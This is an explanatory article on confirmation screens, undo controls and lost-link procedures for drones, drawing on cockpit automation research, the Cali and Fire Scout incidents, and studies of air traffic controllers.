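The staff could also give this order by talking to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text. It can turn ordinary sentences into a structured plan. An operator might say, "Go down and look for a person in a red jacket on the north slope." If the system repeats the sentence and asks for confirmation, the operator recognises their own words and approves them.

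The confirmation step has to show the resulting plan, with its route, heights and actions, as on the screen above. Repeating the words can catch a hearing error, such as "fifty metres" instead of "fifteen", but not a wrong interpretation. The system may have picked a different north slope, interpreted "down" as 30 metres, or translated "a person in a red jacket" into "anything red" because that is all the drone can detect.

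Professional pilots make the same kind of mistake with text that arrives intact. The FAA's *InFO 26005* (2026), a notice to US operators, warns that crews have misread the CPDLC message "CLEARED TO [point] VIA ROUTE CLEARANCE" and acted on it incorrectly. The message gives the aircraft a new route to the point, and the notice stresses that it does not clear the crew to fly directly there. Reading the message aloud would not reveal the error, but loading the route and viewing it on the map probably would.

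Language models can also write a convincing description of a plan that does not match the plan. The text on the screen should therefore come from ordinary software that reads the plan's waypoints and settings. It should also mark any value the operator did not give, as in "Height: 30 m (assumed)", because these values are the most likely to differ from what the operator intended.

The approval should carry the plan's identifier here too. If the drone received only the approved sentence and interpreted it again on board, it might produce a different plan from the one the operator saw. Approval of a serious order should also require a physical action, since a microphone could pick up a "yes" meant for somebody else in the room. A spoken "stop" should take effect without confirmation, like a hold button.

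Lockheed Martin's demonstration included a chat assistant that gave operators options for reassigning the drone's tasks. The company does not report how often the assistant misunderstood a request. A choice from a list is harder to misinterpret, because each option can be a complete plan with its consequences worked out. But an operator who replies "the second one, but stay lower" has given a new order, so the system should show a new draft.

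## Do confirmation steps prevent errors?

A confirmation step can prevent a mistake only if the operator notices the mistake on the screen. The best evidence on how often people do this comes from airliner simulators, where researchers gave pilots flawed route changes and recorded how many they rejected. In one experiment, pilots caught nearly all the changes that would have taken them into a storm but only about half of those with the wrong route. Researchers who study drone operators have mostly measured other things, such as workload or the number of targets found.

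### Pilots reviewing flawed clearances

In *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*, Hahn and Hansman (1992) tested nine airline pilots in a simulator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In each simulated descent, a researcher playing the air traffic controller sent five changes to the pilot's instructions, or clearances, two of which contained a deliberate error. The changes arrived by voice, as text or as a drawing on the cockpit displays. In some descents the pilot typed the new route into the flight management computer, while in others the computer loaded it automatically and the pilot could approve and execute it with two keystrokes.

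| Error | Example | Flawed clearances | Caught at some point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route into bad weather | The new route crosses a line of thunderstorms | 83 | 96% |
| Wrong route | The clearance names a runway that the destination does not have | 52 | 55% |

Hahn and Hansman left out another 28 clearances that sent the aircraft in an apparently illogical direction, because real controllers often give such clearances to space out traffic.

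The pilots probably caught more of the weather errors because the simulator drew the weather radar image on the same map as the route. To notice a missing runway, they had to remember the airport's layout or look it up. When the new clearance also appeared on the map, pilots immediately rejected every route into a storm. When it came as speech or text, they did so only about half the time, although they usually caught the error later.

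A drone's confirmation map should show things that could conflict with the new route, such as power lines and closed airspace. But several pilots said that height restrictions and runway changes were hard to find on the graphical display, and equal numbers ranked text first and graphics first. Hahn and Hansman recommend using both text and graphics.

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested 30 Boeing 757 pilots on eight descents. Each descent contained a different conflict, either in the clearance or in the way the automation would carry it out. The automation needed the pilots' consent to proceed, but they often missed the conflict and consented, especially when they were short of time.

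Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, define the types of conflict. The drone examples in this table are illustrative:

| Conflict | Drone example |
|---|---|
| The goal breaks another rule or constraint | The new search area is inside closed airspace |
| The goal is impossible in the aircraft's current state | An order to "descend" to 60 metres reaches a drone at 40 metres |
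| The automation does less than the person expects | The new route loads, but the old geofence stays in place |
| The automation does more than the person expects | Moving one waypoint restarts the whole survey |
| The automation does the task in an unexpected way | A drone climbs before it flies home |

The pilots did worst on conflicts in how the automation carried out a clearance, and they were most likely to miss these when the automation did more than they expected. In *Risks of Cockpit Automation*, Olson gives the example of a flight management computer that deletes the stored descent profile when a pilot selects a different runway, in case the aircraft will land from the opposite direction. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, the controller still expects the aircraft to keep to the old height limits. Pilots often do not realise that the computer has deleted these limits,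 and then miss an assigned altitude.

This kind of error is hard to catch because the screen correctly shows the runway the pilot chose, and the pilot would have to notice that something else is missing. A confirmation step for a drone should therefore list what the change deletes, even if the operator asked only to add something.

### Does it help to type the change yourself?

In a simulator study by Hahn and Hansman, pilots caught 64% of routing errors when the computer loaded the route change and 42% when they typed it in themselves, even though typing made them handle every part of the route. Typing took longer, which may have left less time to think about where the route led. The simulator's keyboard also differed from a real one, which may have made typing harder, and there were too few cases to be sure the difference was real. Reading the clearance back to the controller had no consistent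 effect.

In a 1999 simulator study that Olson describes, pilots who used automatic loading knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft climbed instead, they were slow to respond or tried to fix an autopilot they assumed was faulty.

Both results could be right. Automatic loading may free people to study the route as a whole, but someone who has not typed in a height has less reason to check the current one. A drone's screen can help by showing both heights, as in "Height: 100 m now, 30 m after the change".

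Trust also seems to matter. Olson (1999) found in a doctoral dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in automation both contributed to missed conflicts. A pilot who trusts the controller has less reason to question a clearance, and a drone operator may be equally reluctant to question a search commander's order. The effect of low trust in automation is harder to explain, but perhaps pilots who distrust it use it less and so know less about what it will do.

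These experiments measure how often pilots notice an error when they have to approve a change. They do not show how many errors the approval step prevents, because they did not compare changes that needed approval with changes that took effect without it. Some pilots who missed an error on the screen might have noticed it once the aircraft began to turn.

### The wrong "R" near Cali

In 1995, American Airlines flight 965 crashed near Cali, Colombia, after its crew executed a change to the wrong waypoint. The Boeing 757 was due to fly over the airport and then land towards the north. Olson recounts that the crew accepted an unexpected clearance to fly straight in and land towards the south, which put them under considerable time pressure.

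The controller then cleared the crew to fly directly to a radio beacon called Rozo. They entered "R", but in the flight management computer that letter stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá. The aircraft turned towards Romeo while descending among mountains. The crew took almost a minute to realise they were off course, and the aircraft later crashed.

On Boeing flight management systems like the 737's, the crew can see a pending course on the map before they execute it. The crew of flight 965 executed their change without checking the pending course. If they had checked it, they would probably have seen that it led away from the airport.

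The computer did not prompt the crew to check a turn away from the airport where they were about to land. After a change of waypoints, it also removed some navigation information from the displays. This contributed to the crew's uncertainty about where they and the nearby waypoints were, and they did not know how close they were to steeply rising ground.

A prompt such as "R = ROMEO, near Bogotá. Turns away from Cali" would have given the crew a better chance of catching the error, but the hurried crew would still have had to read it. Olson cites a review which found that people making decisions under time pressure use less of the available information, or use it more superficially, and tend to stick with one strategy. A hurried drone operator might read only the first line of a confirmation screen, so that line should state the most surprising consequence.

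The accident suggests that a separate approval step is not enough by itself to prevent errors. It is weaker evidence that a better display would have saved the flight, since the crew were already descending and unsure of their position. A similar error could happen with drones if two stored landing sites had the same abbreviation. The software could compare the new destination with the old plan and flag a large, unexplained change of direction.

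### Approving plans for several drones

Approvals take up more of an operator's time as the number of drones grows. A rough estimate is

*share of time spent on approvals = number of drones × reading time ÷ time between changes to each drone.*

Suppose each drone needs a new plan every five minutes and each plan takes 40 seconds to read. Six drones would take up 80% of the operator's time, and eight would need more time than the operator has. Even this assumes that the requests arrive one at a time.

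Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, simulated a network of different kinds of unmanned vehicles. Software assigned the tasks and routes, and prompted the operator to consider new plans at one of three rates. Frequent replanning could raise the operator's workload and worsen the whole system's performance. Operators who ignored the prompts and repeatedly ordered new plans themselves had more work and kept the network from performing at its best.

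People with video game experience tended to work with the software more, and performed better. They may also have been quicker at using the controls, so this does not prove that accepting more prompts would help everyone.

In *Assessing Operator Strategies for Real-time Replanning of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) let operators adjust the rate of the prompts. Most did, but the starting rate influenced their choices throughout the session, and higher starting rates led to worse performance. Designers should therefore choose the default carefully, even if operators can change it.

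The best replanning rate also depends on the mission. In *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, more frequent replanning led the vehicles to destroy more targets but track them less well. Of the drone studies, these replanning experiments come closest to testing confirmation, because operators had to consider plans that software had produced. But the experiments measured system performance and operator workload, so they do not show whether people would notice an unsafe plan.

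Advice can help a busy operator. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025) tested software that suggests what the operator should do next. Participants supervised six simulated drones searching a town for missing people. Forty people took part, in two groups. The first worked without the software, and Barr and colleagues used that group's results to train it. The second completed some searches with the software and some without.

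The software offered up to three suggestions at a time, and operators could ignore them. With its help, the second group found 20% more targets and searched 26.2% more of the area. Their workload ratings barely changed, at 57.5 with the software and 58.9 without it.

Operators usually followed the suggestions. With the software, they changed the drones' search settings or the difficulty rating of an area 6.75 times on average, and 4.25 of those changes came directly from its advice. Without it, they made 2.25 changes on average. But the experiment did not include deliberately bad suggestions, so it does not show whether operators would reject one. Operators also had to approve suspected targets both with and without the advice, so the comparison does not test that approval step.

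Operators may miss a request for approval if it is displayed separately from the drones' alerts. In an early trial, Barr and colleagues first put the software's suggestions in a different tab from the alerts. Operators felt under pressure to answer the alerts and often missed the suggestions. The team then put both in one list, in different colours.

*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested a different way to get an operator's attention. Eighteen people monitored a simulated car and a simulated drone as up to three other vehicles or drones approached. They watched screens, wore a vest that vibrated to show the direction of each hazard, or used both. With the vest alone, the screens were off. After each trial, they reported what they had noticed, then rated their awareness and workload.

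| Display | Awareness, car | Awareness, drone | Workload, car | Workload, drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screens | 21.28 | 15.98 | 4.74 | 5.44 |
| Vest | 23.69 | 21.52 | 4.64 | 5.53 |
| Both | 25.45 | 21.52 | 4.81 | 5.79 |

(Wang and colleagues' text gives 23.69 for awareness of the car with both displays, but the scores for its components support the 25.45 in their results table.)

People rated their awareness lower and their workload higher with the drone, which had hazards above and below it as well as on every side. The vest raised their awareness ratings without significantly increasing workload. The main results are participants' own ratings, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier work linking this awareness scale to confidence, so someone can feel well informed and still approve the wrong plan.

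The participants only had to watch and report, with no time limit and no changes to approve. The results suggest that a vibration could alert an operator to a drone that needs attention, but they do not show that it would help the operator find a mistake in the drone's new plan.

### Approving from habit

People tend to respond less to something the more often they encounter it, which psychologists call habituation. Computer users who see many security warnings, for example, can learn to dismiss them without reading them. A drone operator could do the same with a confirmation screen.

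If one mid-mission update in 200 contained a serious mistake, the operator would learn from the other 199 that pressing "confirm" is safe. But in Hahn and Hansman's experiment, two in every five changes were wrong, and each of Olson and Sarter's descents contained a conflict. Those pilots had good reason to be suspicious, so people doing routine work might well catch fewer errors. The experiments were also too short to show the effect of months of approvals. Hahn and Hansman's pilots were each due to fly ten descents of about 20 minutes.

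It is unclear how much of the experience with computer warnings applies to drones. Many warnings look nearly identical each time and interrupt something the user already wants to do. A drone's confirmation screen can show a different map and different figures for each change, which gives the operator more reason to look. But if every approval uses the same one-second press, the press can still become automatic.

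The most direct remedy is to ask for confirmation less often. If an operator makes 40 changes a day and only four involve a new goal or a parcel drop, confirming only those four cuts prompts by 90%. The other 36 still need runtime checks and a way for the operator to reverse them.

The software can also gather more evidence before requesting a decision. In Barr and colleagues' search system, a drone that was fairly unsure about a possible target took a closer look by itself. The operator received an alert but did not have to respond. If the drone's confidence increased, it waited for the operator's decision; otherwise, it moved on. This reduces the number of decisions the operator must make, but the drone may dismiss a real person without anyone checking.

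Instead of a simple yes, the operator can also be given a choice between outcomes, which for the search drone might be "land by itself" and "hover and ask". Someone in a hurry can still choose the first option out of habit, so the buttons should describe what the drone will do. This is a reasonable inference, but it needs testing with operators who have used the same screen for weeks.

### Delay and blame

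A confirmation step is least useful in an emergency. The drone keeps moving while the operator confirms, and Olson and Sarter found that pilots under time pressure were worse at spotting conflicts. The step can therefore cause a dangerous delay and still fail to catch the mistake, which is another reason to let a hold take effect without confirmation.

Even in less urgent situations, a request for approval often arrives at a bad time. Olson uses the term "clumsy automation" for systems that reduce work when a pilot has little to do and add to it when the pilot is busy. A confirmation screen can also add work when the pilot is already busy, because missions tend to change when something has gone wrong.

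Letting the automation act unless someone objects avoids waiting for approval, but the person still has to decide when to intervene. Dekker and Woods call this a dilemma in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, because an early objection may stop a plan that would have worked, while a late one may leave no time for an alternative. They studied it with controllers, pilots and dispatchers, using proposed rules that would give aircraft more control over their own paths.

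The objection about blame is harder to answer. Once an operator has pressed "confirm", a manufacturer or employer can point to the record and say that the operator accepted the risk. But the trained professional pilots in Olson and Sarter's study often agreed to actions whose consequences they had not noticed. A logged approval is therefore weak evidence that the operator understood the plan.

Olson describes a "responsibility-authority double bind", in which a person is responsible for a system but cannot take all the actions needed to control it. This can happen even when the person is allowed to say no. In one study Olson cites, pilots often followed risky suggestions from a computerised planning aid that sometimes failed to account for where a storm was heading. If a plan is too complicated to check in the time available, the right to reject it gives the operator little control.

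Showing the operator the consequences of a change helps prevent errors, provided they can also edit the plan, ask for another one and stop the drone afterwards. The log should record exactly what the screen showed, how long the operator had to read it and how many other drones needed attention, so that investigators can judge whether the operator had a fair chance to find the mistake. At Nogales, for instance, the pilot had not used his checklist, but the console had also hidden the engine data he needed.

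### When undo is a better choice

For some changes, an undo button can replace the confirmation step. The drone then carries out correct orders without waiting for confirmation, and the operator can see what it actually does. Olson and Sarter attribute the pilots' missed conflicts partly to difficulty predicting what the automation would do, and a turn in the wrong direction may be easier to notice than an error in a preview.

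A drone cannot return to the exact state it was in before the order, because it has moved and used energy. In the earlier battery example, a drone was 4 kilometres from home with 200 seconds of survey work left. It could finish the survey and get home with 120 seconds of battery beyond its reserve. Suppose the operator mistakenly sends it further out. With the wind behind it, each second of outward flight takes two more seconds to reverse, so it uses three seconds of battery in total. The time available to undo the order and still finish the survey is

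*120 ÷ 3 = 40 seconds.*

After that, and until about 107 seconds after the mistake, the drone can still get home with its reserve by abandoning some or all of the survey. The undo button could show "Return to survey: 40 seconds left" and then change to "Return home". Labelling it "Undo" for the whole flight would be misleading, because the drone can't always reverse the mistake.

Undo works poorly for changes that do harm before anyone can reverse them. It cannot retrieve a parcel that has fallen into a river or cancel an entry into closed airspace. Near Cali, turning back towards the old route would not by itself have restored the height the aircraft had lost. An undo order also needs the command link, so if the link fails just after a mistaken order, the drone will keep following that order. In these cases, a check is needed before the drone acts.

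Where undo is suitable, it should take a single action. In a study of pilots that Olson cites, more than 75% of reported problems with overriding automation involved reprogramming it rather than taking manual control. An operator who has just been surprised by a drone should not have to rebuild the old route from memory. *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems* (Tessier and Dehais, 2012) describes an experiment in which a conflict with the automation narrowed the operator's attention and led them to persist with the same behaviour. The Thames Valley pilot's five attempts to send his drone home may be an example of this.

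A quick undo also depends on where the old plan is stored. Under MAVLink's standard procedure, the drone discards its old plan when it accepts a new one, so the ground station would have to upload the old one again. On the slow link in the earlier example, a 40-item upload took 41 seconds, longer than the 40 seconds available here. The drone would therefore need to keep the old plan on board, along with a record of which waypoints it had completed. It would also have to check the route back before taking it, because undoing a change is also a mid-mission update.

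## What should the aircraft do when the link stays lost?

When the command link stays down, the operator cannot undo or change anything, and the aircraft must follow its lost-link procedure. *UAS Contingency Management*, by Fern, Rorie and Shively, describes the usual procedure for larger drones, in which the aircraft flies a stored route back to base, where the operator can reconnect through a direct radio link. The details vary between aircraft and missions. When the paper was written, US operators agreed on them with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) case by case.

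A lost link need not be an emergency if the aircraft does what its crew and the air traffic controllers expect. The National Academies call it a "flyaway" when the pilot cannot control the aircraft and it no longer behaves in a predictable or planned way.

### From silence to landing

A full lost-link procedure has six stages, though many aircraft skip some or combine them:

| Stage | What the aircraft does | What ends the stage |
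|---|---|---|
| Detect | Measures the time since the last message from the ground | A set period of silence |
| Wait | Continues its plan, hovers or circles | The link returns, or a second timer runs out |
| Signal | Transmits a transponder code for lost communications | The link returns |
| Reconnect | Climbs, or flies to a place where the link worked | The link returns, or the battery limit approaches |
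| Leave | Returns to base or diverts to another landing site | Arrival |
| Finish | Lands, or ends the flight where a crash would do the least harm | – |

The aircraft should signal before it makes any unexpected turn, so that controllers have time to move other traffic. Its crew should also call the controllers, because the crew knows what the stored procedure will make the aircraft do next.

Climbing can restore a link because hills and buildings block many radio signals. For example, if a 40-metre ridge stands 1 kilometre from a ground antenna, a straight line from the antenna over the top of the ridge rises 40 metres per kilometre. A drone on the far side, 3 kilometres from the antenna, must therefore be above 120 metres to have line of sight. If it were at 100 metres, it could restore its link with a short climb. At 4 kilometres, it would need to be above 160 metres, which local height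 limits might not allow.

The other common method is to fly back to the last waypoint where the link worked. Nagarajan and colleagues cite a system that uses both methods, but they point out that the manoeuvre is predictable only to people who know the link has failed. The pilot of a passing aircraft may just see a drone turn round or climb.

The last stage depends heavily on where the drone is. In the Hohe See wind farm plan, a drone that cannot get home may deliberately crash into the sea to protect people and turbines. Nagarajan and colleagues rule out a deliberate crash for a drone carrying aid into a disaster area, because nobody can be sure which ground is empty and the aid agency may need the drone for its next delivery.

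### What each timer trades away

A longer detection timer produces fewer false alarms but lets the drone fly unsupervised for longer. The best setting depends on how long interruptions usually last. In an invented example, an operator's flight logs contain 100 gaps in the link. Eighty lasted under 5 seconds, 15 lasted 5 to 30 seconds, four lasted 30 seconds to 2 minutes, and one never ended.

| Timer | Gaps that start the procedure | Gaps that would have ended anyway | Distance flown first, at 15 m/s |
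|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 20 | 19 | 75 m |
| 30 seconds | 5 | 4 | 450 m |
| 2 minutes | 1 | 0 | 1,800 m |

With the shortest timer, 19 out of 20 alarms are false. If each one sends the drone home, the drone will rarely finish a mission and will make many unexpected turns. The longest timer produces no false alarms, but the drone covers nearly 2 kilometres before it reacts.

The aircraft can respond in stages. A multirotor could hover after 5 seconds, which disrupts the mission little if the link comes straight back, and turn for home after 30 seconds. A fixed-wing aircraft would have to circle instead of hovering, so it might do better to continue along its route for the first 30 seconds.

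The second timer sets how long the aircraft waits, and the aircraft must have enough energy for that wait. The drone in the earlier battery example could hover for 320 seconds before turning for home, but could fly outwards for only about 107. If it kept flying outwards during a fixed two-minute wait, it would end up using 40 seconds of its reserve. The software should therefore recalculate the latest safe turning time throughout the flight and treat the stored timer only as a maximum.

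The link can also return briefly and fail again. If one message is enough to cancel the procedure, a drone at the edge of radio range could repeatedly turn for home, regain the link, turn back towards its mission and lose the link again, until its battery ran low. Requiring ten seconds of steady contact before the procedure can end would prevent most of this. Even then, resuming the old mission automatically is risky, because the drone has used energy and may have moved a long way. It is safer to keep flying the procedure until the operator has seen the drone's current state and sent a new order.

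### When the mission changes but the procedure does not

A lost-link procedure is part of the mission plan, but it is easy to forget because the aircraft almost never uses it. The Predator pilot who moved to a new area forgot to raise his lost-link altitude.

Suppose the lost-link procedure for the drone in the battery example is to hover for 150 seconds and then fly straight home at a height of 100 metres. The operator moves its survey to the other side of a ridge, still 4 kilometres from home. The ridge is 180 metres high, so the stored return path now runs into the hillside. Later, the authorities close an area on the way home.

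Each problem has a simple solution. Raising the return height to 210 metres adds 110 metres of climb, which takes 37 seconds at 3 metres a second. Flying round the closed area adds 1.5 kilometres, which takes 150 seconds against the wind.

| Return path | Battery to spare before waiting | Left after a 150-second hover |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 320 s | 170 s |
| Higher | 283 s | 133 s |
| Round the closed area | 170 s | 20 s |
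| Higher and round the closed area | 133 s | −17 s |

Either correction works on its own. With both, the drone uses 17 seconds of its reserve, and probably more, because climbing takes more power than level flight, so the hover has to be shorter too. An operator who checked the height, route and timer on separate screens could approve each one and still have an unsafe procedure.

The closure also made the procedure unsafe even though the mission had not changed. Software on the ground should therefore recheck the return path whenever the airspace, the wind or the mission changes, and warn the operator of any problem while the link still works. It should check the return path from points all along the new route, because a path home that is safe from the near end of a survey may cross a hill from the far end.

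The new lost-link procedure should take effect at the same moment as the new mission, under the same plan identifier. If the autopilot accepts them only as separate uploads, the upload order described earlier applies. The procedure should also cover losing the link during the changeover. For example, a patrol drone halfway down to its search height could finish the changeover and search, or climb again and go home. Either may be reasonable, but the procedure has to work from every state the drone can be in during the changeover, just as a computed changeover does.

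The confirmation screen for the missing-person search should therefore have one more entry:

> If the link fails, the aircraft hovers for 30 seconds, climbs to 100 m and flies home east of the power line. It does **not** land at a red object.

By the time the operator approved that search, the drone's estimate had it getting home with 65 seconds more than its reserve. The hover and the 70-metre climb use about 53 of those seconds. A one-minute hover would have cut into the reserve, even though it sounds more cautious.

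The last sentence deals with a conflict between the mission and the procedure. The search plan let the drone land at a red object by itself, unless the operator chose "hover and ask". Once the link has failed, the drone cannot reach the operator, and without another instruction it could hover over a red tent until its battery ran down. Any step that waits for a person needs a stored answer for when that person cannot reply.

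### The Fire Scout near Washington

On 2 August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout helicopter did not follow its lost-link procedure during a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. FlightGlobal (2010) reports that its operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off. The helicopter then flew into the restricted airspace around Washington, DC.

Navy captain Tim Dunigan gave the distance as 23 miles to the north or north-west, according to The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!*, which relays an Aviation Week report. FlightGlobal gives 32 kilometres and 20 nautical miles, but 20 nautical miles is 37 kilometres, or 23 ordinary miles, so the kilometre figure is probably a conversion error.

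CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* quotes a Navy spokesman as saying that the helicopter was about 40 miles from Washington and that the controllers were out of contact with it for about 20 minutes. If it covered the whole 23 miles in that time, it averaged about 60 knots. The operators regained the link by switching to another ground control station, whereas switching consoles at Nogales had stopped the engine. They then landed the helicopter at Webster Field, a nearby Navy airfield. The original fault may therefore have been in the first station or its radio, though none of the three reports explains why the link failed.

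The accounts differ on what the helicopter should have done:

| Account | Expected behaviour | What it did instead |
|---|---|---|
| FlightGlobal | Return to base | Veered north-west, away from the base |
| The Register | Follow its stored procedure; drones normally circle until contact returns | Continued on its course |
| CBS News | Fly a programmed route over Webster Field | Flew off the route |

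Some of these differences may be a matter of wording. CBS News may be describing the planned test flight rather than the response to a lost link. The Register's remark about circling applies to drones in general. Of the three, only FlightGlobal names the programmed response for this aircraft. But "veered" and "continued on its course" are hard to reconcile without a map of the flight.

The accounts also differ on whether the operators played a part. According to The Register, a command apparently reached the Fire Scout just as it was about to start its lost-link procedure, and the helicopter abandoned the procedure. The article calls this an unfortunate user action but does not blame the crew. A Navy admiral attributed the problem to flawed software logic. The Navy statements in FlightGlobal and CBS News do not mention a command.

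If The Register's version is right, the result depended on which of two events came first, a situation programmers call a race condition. The reports do not describe the code, but a simple error could produce this behaviour. For example, the software might mark the link as restored and cancel the lost-link procedure whenever any command arrives. If the link then failed again and the software did not restart its silence timer, nothing would trigger the procedure again and the aircraft would keep flying.

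Testers can look for this by sending commands just before, just as and just after the procedure starts. In each case, the aircraft should end up either with a complete plan from the operator or with the lost-link procedure still running. The timer should restart after every message, including the one that cancelled the procedure. Commands at this moment are not rare, because an operator who has just lost contact with a drone will keep pressing buttons.

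The Fire Scout's transponder, unlike the Predator's at Nogales, kept working and signalled lost communications, and Navy controllers stayed in touch with the FAA throughout. Such a signal lets controllers keep other aircraft away from the drone even if it does not return.

The Navy restricted Fire Scout flights, wrote a software correction and expected to resume flying in early September. Its spokesman said the aircraft had flown about 1,000 hours with no similar incident. That is too little flying to establish how often such incidents happen. Under the usual statistical assumptions, one incident in 1,000 hours is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in 180 hours to one in about 40,000 hours.

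If an aircraft doesn't follow its lost-link procedure and nobody can regain control, there may be no good options. The Register mentions an MQ-9 Reaper over Afghanistan that failed to follow its safety procedures. A crewed US fighter shot it down before it could cross the border.

### Twelve controllers and five procedures

Aircraft that follow their lost-link procedures can still cause trouble for air traffic controllers. Fern and colleagues tested how much trouble they cause in a simulation for NASA. They expected sudden or large manoeuvres to increase controllers' workload and make the airspace less safe and efficient.

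Twelve retired controllers took part. They had an average of 25 years' experience in approach control, and all had worked in the busy southern California airspace that the simulator reproduced. In each 17-minute run, they guided airliners towards Los Angeles and Ontario airports while one drone crossed their sector from north to south at 110 knots. Each controller worked through five situations twice, then ranked the four in which something went wrong:

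| What happened | What the drone did | When it started | Controllers' preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Flew its planned route | – | Not ranked |
| Lost link | Kept its course and returned to 14,000 feet | After 1 minute | First |
| Lost link | Turned back to base | After 8 minutes | Second |
| Lost link | Turned back to base | After 1 minute | Third |
| Falling oil pressure | Descended about 10,000 feet to land in the sector | At once | Last |

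At 110 knots, a drone that loses its link flies 1.8 nautical miles before turning back if it waits one minute, and 14.7 if it waits eight. The longer wait gives the controller time to clear a path, but with no wind it adds 14 minutes to the flight, because the drone has to fly the extra distance out and back.

Fern and colleagues found no significant difference between the five situations in how often aircraft came too close, how quickly controllers accepted aircraft from neighbouring sectors, or how far and how long the airliners flew. Aircraft counted as too close when they were within both 3 nautical miles sideways and 1,000 feet vertically of each other. The average time controllers took to accept an aircraft ranged from 57.5 to 62.7 seconds, and the average distance airliners flew through the sector varied by less than a quarter of a nautical mile.

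The controllers' own workload ratings did not differ significantly either. They were highest, at 4.02 out of 7, when nothing went wrong, and lowest, at 3.64, when the drone turned back after eight minutes. But the controllers ranked the procedures in the same order for safety, efficiency and workload, from the smallest and latest manoeuvres to the largest and most sudden.

The choice of procedure may still make a difference. Runs averaged 0.83 losses of separation when the drone turned back after one minute and 0.46 when it made the emergency landing. With so few controllers, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size. Oddly, the least popular procedure had the fewest losses.

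Fern and colleagues give several other reasons for caution. There was always a drone in the sector, so they could not measure the effect of the drone itself. They used only one traffic pattern, with no planned conflicts. Most of the procedures were ones the FAA had already agreed to because they caused little disruption, and none was deliberately disruptive to test whether the measurements could detect a problem. The controllers were also unusually skilled and were used to fitting slow police helicopters in among the airliners.

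Two more features probably made the task easier. A pilot following a script told the controllers about each emergency, so they always had somebody to talk to. The drone also had problems in eight of their ten runs, so they must soon have come to expect them, even though nobody had warned them. Controllers who handle one lost link a year, with no pilot to talk to, could find it much harder.

Fern and colleagues recommend that standard procedures keep changes of heading and height as small as possible. The controllers' consistent preferences support this better than the performance data do. But it conflicts with other aims of a lost-link procedure, because climbing may restore the link and turning back early saves battery. The controllers' preference should count most for a large aircraft in busy airspace, which usually has enough fuel to keep its course for a few minutes. It matters less for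 a small battery-powered drone over empty farmland, which has less energy to spare and fewer aircraft nearby to disturb.

### Should the aircraft choose its own goal?

A single stored response may not suit the point in the flight when the link fails. If a drone loses its link 18 minutes into a 20-minute delivery flight and its procedure is to return home, it will fly for another 18 minutes without a link, when it could have landed at its destination in two.

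Nagarajan and colleagues want aircraft to make this sort of choice on board. They distinguish a tactical response, which deals with the immediate danger, from a strategic one, which changes the mission's goals by dropping, adding or reordering them. Today's lost-link procedures are tactical, and they usually don't account for how important the delivery is or how much of the mission is left.

The proposed system has three parts. The first generates possible plans, the second ranks them by how much of the mission they achieve and how likely the aircraft is to survive, and the third carries out the chosen plan. For example, if two plans achieve the same goals, the one with more landing sites within reach ranks higher. The initial reaction to a lost link would still be automatic, because there may be no time to compare plans.

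The following comparison applies this idea to a cargo drone that has lost its link on the way to airport B. The numbers are invented:

| Plan | Flight without a link | Other landing sites in reach | Cargo delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue to B | 12 min | 1 | Yes |
| Divert to C | 8 min | 0 | No |
| Return to A | 25 min | 2 | No |

A fixed rule to return home would send the drone on the longest flight. A rule to take the shortest flight would send it to C, but if C turned out to be blocked, the drone would have nowhere else to go. Continuing to B looks best if the cargo is urgent. If the cargo is a box of spare parts, returning to A may be better, if there is enough fuel. The aircraft can do the calculations, but a person has to decide beforehand how much a delivery is worth compared with the risk of losing the drone.

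The ranking also depends on information that may no longer reach the aircraft. If B closed its runway a minute after the link failed, the drone would not know, even if the operator did. Nagarajan and colleagues say that losing contact with the operator should not be critical for a highly autonomous aircraft, but that it would still need a lasting connection to services on the ground unless its own sensors could replace them. The drone would then depend on another radio link, which could also fail. Using a separate network would help, but one fault could still break both links if they use the same mobile phone masts.

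Fixed procedures let people on the ground work out where the aircraft will go. The Fire Scout's operators and the FAA had to follow a helicopter whose next move they could not predict. A drone that chooses sensibly among three airports could create some of the same uncertainty, because it cannot send its choice to the operator.

A reasonable compromise is to choose destinations in advance, based on where the link fails. The plan could send the drone back to A if the link fails before waypoint 6, to C if it fails between waypoints 6 and 9, and on to B if it fails after that. Controllers could have the same list. The aircraft would deviate from the list only if a runtime check showed that the listed destination was unsafe or out of range, and it could use its transponder to warn controllers of the change.

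Losing the link should also reduce what the aircraft may do. It may drop goals, shorten its route and land at an approved site, because somebody has already accepted those outcomes. It should not enter airspace that needs new permission, release a parcel near people or take on a task nobody has approved. Where to set these limits is a judgement about authority that better software would not settle.

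There is little evidence yet for the more ambitious version. Nagarajan and colleagues have set out requirements but have not yet built or flown the combined system. They cite work from 2009 showing that a drone's own computer could weigh several criteria when planning a route, but only towards a single goal. An established design for mission software leaves changes of plan to the pilot in command, whom the aircraft cannot reach while the link is lost.

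### The rules in December 2026

AVweb reported on 3 December 2026 that Part 108, the proposed US rule for flights beyond the operator's sight, was still not final. The FAA had published the proposal in August 2025, after missing a September 2024 deadline.

The final rule may not differ much. In FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* (2026), Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Transportation Department, said that what the public had already seen was very much what was coming. He said the delay was partly due to wanting to avoid tying the rule to particular technologies.

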